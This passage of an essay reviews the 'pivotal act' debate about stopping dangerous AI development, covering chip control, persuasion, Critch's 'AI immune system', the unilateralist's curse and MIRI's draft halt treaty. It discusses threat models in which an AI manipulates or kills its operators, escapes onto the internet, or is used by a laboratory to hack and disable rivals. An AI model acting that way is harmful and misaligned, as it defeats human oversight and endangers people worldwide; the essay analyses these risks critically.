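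Yudkowsky granted that if governments controlled all the chips for training AI, the great powers might keep a less treacherous kind of AGI to themselves for seven years. By the estimate used in that discussion, better software would cut the hardware needed by a factor of 44 in that time. At MIRI's more recent estimate of a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year, the same gain would take 11 to 16 months. The two estimates concern different kinds of AI, and progress would slow if governments locked up most of the chips, so the comparison is rough. Still, controlling chips would probably hold others back for much less time than seemed likely in 2021.

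### Persuasion and regulation

Ngo suggested two ways AI could help governments end the race. It could monitor every project that might produce AGI, well enough for the United States and China to work together without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to frighten the world's main decision-makers into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that if they would, they could start without waiting for AI. He also argued that an AI with arguments that compelling would be superhuman at manipulating people, which he considered one of the worst skills to try to align.

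This last reply treats two kinds of persuasion as one. An AI that can talk anyone into anything is dangerous, but evidence can also frighten people because it is true and easy to check, and presenting it takes no special skill. Critch relies on such evidence. He expects companies to develop surprising capabilities before they reach AGI, and thinks they should show these to influential outsiders who had believed them impossible. The outsiders could then help regulate AI, so that no company had to do it alone and by force at the last minute.

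John Wentworth objected, in the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Banning it should be easier than banning dangerous AI, since everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no great fortune to be made from the research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned before they discussed something harder. Another reader suggested a difference that might help Critch's case. Gain-of-function research threatens people much more than it threatens governments, but governments would feel directly threatened by a demonstration that an AI could overthrow them.

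More than a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for this objection, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI. He still didn't expect a ban. Events since then have supported both sides. In May 2025 the US government suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is far less than a worldwide ban. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind. In the following months industry leaders proposed ways to slow down, and the US and Chinese governments discussed AI, but they have published no limit on what anyone may build.

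Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about policy. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that a decision not to build powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He still gives policy a much better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He argues that preferring to bet on a laboratory seizing power requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about governments to justify it.

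### Could a weak AI do it?

Building something harmless is easy. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He thinks there is no "pivotal weak act", a task that a harmless AI could perform and that would also stop everyone else from destroying the world. He argues that people could already do any task easy enough for a weak AI, and that a mind able to do what people can't would be dangerous.

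Ngo thought an AI might understand science better than any human and still do little to pursue goals of its own, so people could ask it for plans and carry them out themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the danger is in the plan. He said a one-line program that prints advice to save the world is safe but useless. A plan that worked would have to steer events past every obstacle, and a mind able to find it could find plans for other purposes too. He compared limiting such a mind to one purpose to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones.

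Ngo then asked whether training might produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its effort on the task and only 1 percent on manipulating the people carrying out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For the system not to be lethal, he said, it would have to think about this so little that it never finished the thought.

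Yudkowsky is too quick to say that people could already do anything a weak AI could. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could check and repair more software than all the world's engineers. After several frightening incidents, people might also accept things they would have rejected in 2021.

Christiano expected AI to speed up research, including alignment research, well before it became catastrophically dangerous, and so far 2026 has fit his view better than Yudkowsky's. As Kai Williams reported, a mathematician has used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also helped roughly double Anthropic's pace of progress, and it has not taken over. Yudkowsky had granted in 2021 that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without being dangerous. But nobody has found a way to use these systems to stop the next laboratory from building dangerous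 AI, and most of their uses help that laboratory.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch's main objection is that a plan for a pivotal act does harm years before the act. He means plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily with violence. A laboratory might hack into its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or use AI to run media campaigns until the law closed those competitors down. Or it might show that it could do such things and threaten to do them.

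According to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, such a laboratory would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. These people would cooperate badly with outsiders, and as the team grew they would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would be under pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Other laboratories would hear of the plan from staff who changed jobs and, fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, would take more risks to build a powerful system first.

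In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the laboratory's own chief executive should be nervous, because employees who are willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Wentworth replied that listing drawbacks isn't enough without comparing the two routes. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react. If a unilateral act were a hundred times more likely to succeed, distrust would have to ruin 99 out of every 100 attempts to cancel that advantage. But Wentworth gave no calculation for his estimate, and he compared only the chances of success. A failed pivotal act could start a war or release the kind of AI it was meant to prevent, whereas a failed attempt at a treaty leaves the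 world roughly where it was, apart from the lost time.

A different reader doubted that such plans would make the race worse, since companies already have many reasons to race. Another suggested a compromise: nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds it can destroy all competing projects should do so. By then, the team would have learned that AI can advance very fast and that existing regulation had not stopped it. This compromise would avoid recruiting people to commit a pivotal act, but rivals would still be afraid, because if they knew laboratories were expected to behave this way, they would have to treat each one as a possible attacker.

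Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency without hurting anyone, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion. These tools could be used against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or a country that was building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them.

### The "AI immune system"

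Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about a world-changing outcome piece by piece. In his example, an "AI immune system", the whole internet becomes much more secure, including satellites and household devices, and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch doesn't predict that the process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world wouldn't change all at once, and more practical, because it wouldn't constantly alarm people.

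Yudkowsky replied mostly by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included AI drones to kill leaders who resisted. He had chosen burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how frightening any such act would be. He thought Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague.

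A reader who knew about hardware security objected that the emitters would probably need chemical explosives. That would effectively make them missiles, so a false alarm would mean a missile strike. A system in the United States might fire into China if the suspected AI were there.

These are fair questions, and Critch's post doesn't answer them. Dividing the work among forty governments changes who decides and gives more people a chance to catch a mistake, but the pulse would do just as much harm to a country that never agreed to it. The division is enough for Critch's argument about fear and racing, since no laboratory has to worry that another is about to seize control, but it doesn't show that governments would ever build the device.

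### Many modest reductions

Christiano thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AI can make the world safer by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up what he calls "free energy", meaning the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, a rogue AI would have less to exploit if other AIs had already fixed software flaws and put spare computers to use. No single measure has to be decisive. If the risk is 50 percent and ten measures each remove a fifth of what remains, it falls to about 5 percent, even though no measure removes more than ten percentage points.

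Yudkowsky's second premise is a problem for this calculation because new groups become able to build AGI every year, and the defences have to hold against all of them. If the measures leave a 5 percent risk each year, the chance of catastrophe within twenty years is 64 percent. The modest approach therefore has to keep improving the defences faster than the number of attackers grows. Christiano expects AI to help with that too.

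Other critics complain that the concept draws people towards heroics, when most of the safety in a complicated system comes from ordinary work. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding protection at many points, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Nobody would design a nuclear industry to rely on commandos, even though commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room in time.

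Defenders of the concept answer that a general rule about complicated systems can't tell us which cases are exceptions. Engineers also learned much of what they know about reactors from accidents, and nobody would be left to learn from the accident that Yudkowsky fears. The defenders think vague plans are comforting because they don't have to name the step that ends the danger. This is a good reason to ask for detail, but it doesn't follow that a detailed plan must contain one enormous step.

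*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term leaves open what the defence would look like, but makes clear that an aligned AI must be capable enough to contribute to it. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky would remain, because it is about how capable the AI needs to be.

### The day after

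Even a successful act may gain little time. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, factories will produce as much in the next year as exists today. Destroying every chip but sparing the factories would therefore gain about a year, and destroying the factories too would gain more. In *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one contributor considers a delay of ten years and doubts that the world would obviously be better off afterward. But for someone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, that delay would give 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

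The laboratory would also have to withstand or win over every government that objected, or those governments would rebuild the factories. One of Critch's readers thought that an AI able to do this safely would not be much easier to build than one that people could trust with everything. Another suggested nanomachines that would keep destroying GPUs indefinitely and do nothing else, but the first reader expected people to design chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs.

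Christiano argues that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate any other policy, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to gain such power in secret, and how forcefully governments would react if they found out. A team that intends only a limited act may therefore be unable to keep it limited.

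### Acting for everyone

A pivotal act would affect about eight billion people, almost none of whom would have agreed to it. Its defenders can argue that an emergency justifies acting without consent, as when someone breaks down a stranger's door to put out a fire, and that laboratories that build unsafe AI are already risking everyone's lives without asking. But this defense requires good reason to believe that the emergency is real and that the act won't make things worse.

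The case for a pivotal act depends heavily on how likely extinction is without one. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who got that far could probably bring the chance below 5 percent with slightly more effort. If the alternative is almost certain extinction, as he believes, the risk is well worth taking. To someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, taking it would be one of the worst crimes ever contemplated. A laboratory that acted on Yudkowsky's estimate would be imposing that estimate on everyone who held the lower one.

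Critch at first called his alternative "legitimate" regulation. A reader objected that officials use the word to dismiss whatever they dislike, and that a COVID-19 test can work without a regulator's approval. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to regulation by a broader base of "consensual actors". The new wording is better because official approval doesn't guarantee consent. A government that carried out a pivotal act under its own laws would still be acting without the consent of people outside its borders.

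The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a further problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories could each perform an act that would be a disaster, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65 percent. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. If their mistakes always coincided, the chance that at least one acts would fall to 10 percent.

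The reader who proposed the compromise about well-meaning teams thought that each team could weigh the risk that its AI was unaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect a systematic bias. The curse arises even without one, because even if each laboratory is right nine times out of ten, as in the example, a single laboratory that is wrong can decide for all the others.

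One remedy is for a laboratory to act only if most of the others would do the same. If at least six of the ten have to agree, the chance of a disaster falls to about 1 in 7,000. Requiring everyone to agree, however, would often block good proposals. If a good treaty needs ten governments and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 65 percent of the time. This is one reason to share Yudkowsky's pessimism about worldwide agreements. Requiring only a majority would usually avoid both mistakes, if the majority could make the minority comply.

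### MIRI turns to governments

Yudkowsky and MIRI now put their hopes in the kind of agreement he used to dismiss. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use for training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. He also argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike.

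In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

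That November, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips, and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

The draft resembles the first of Ngo's suggestions from 2021, monitoring by the United States and China, which Yudkowsky had said was politically infeasible. He changed course because he had come to believe that nobody was on the way to building the powerful, aligned AI that a pivotal act requires, not because governments had impressed him. If the fifth step of the argument is impossible, the best remaining hope is that the third premise is wrong and governments can be persuaded.

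Critch had taken a similar view in 2022. He told Yudkowsky that he might bet the same way about governments if he were looking in from outside the universe, but that he saw no use in giving up on them.

### Would a halt be a pivotal process?

An agreed halt has the form of a pivotal process, since many institutions would carry it out over many steps and no single laboratory would need overwhelming power. It also doesn't require advanced AI. When Ngo proposed monitoring, Yudkowsky asked why people shouldn't do it immediately if it was possible. MIRI is now in effect trying to do that.

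The resemblance is weaker on consent. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and a treaty between them would bind many of the rest through pressure. Ngo thought such pressure could work. He guessed that if Britain had seriously tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and the United States had seriously objected, Britain would have given way. To a small country, a halt imposed by two superpowers and backed by air strikes might look much like a pivotal act by two countries. But the halt would at least come from governments that other governments can bargain with, and that could revise it if it proved to be a mistake.

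A halt would also have to be enforced, not just declared. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, pointed out that the treaty banning biological weapons has no provisions for verification, because the great powers didn't care much about such weapons. The nuclear and chemical treaties did have them, and worked. The equivalent failure for AI would be for every country to sign an unenforced statement of safety principles and go on building AGI. Yudkowsky found this entirely plausible.

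Counting chips would not be enough either. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft. If algorithms kept improving at the rate MIRI estimates, in one to two years developers could train equally capable models without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than data centres because a researcher needs only a few chips to begin testing a new idea.

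By Yudkowsky's definition, a halt is pivotal only if it drastically improves the odds, and a temporary halt doesn't do that by itself. He hopes people would use the time to enhance human intelligence until someone is smart enough to solve alignment. That could take decades, and the agreement to halt would have to survive changes of government in every major power until then.
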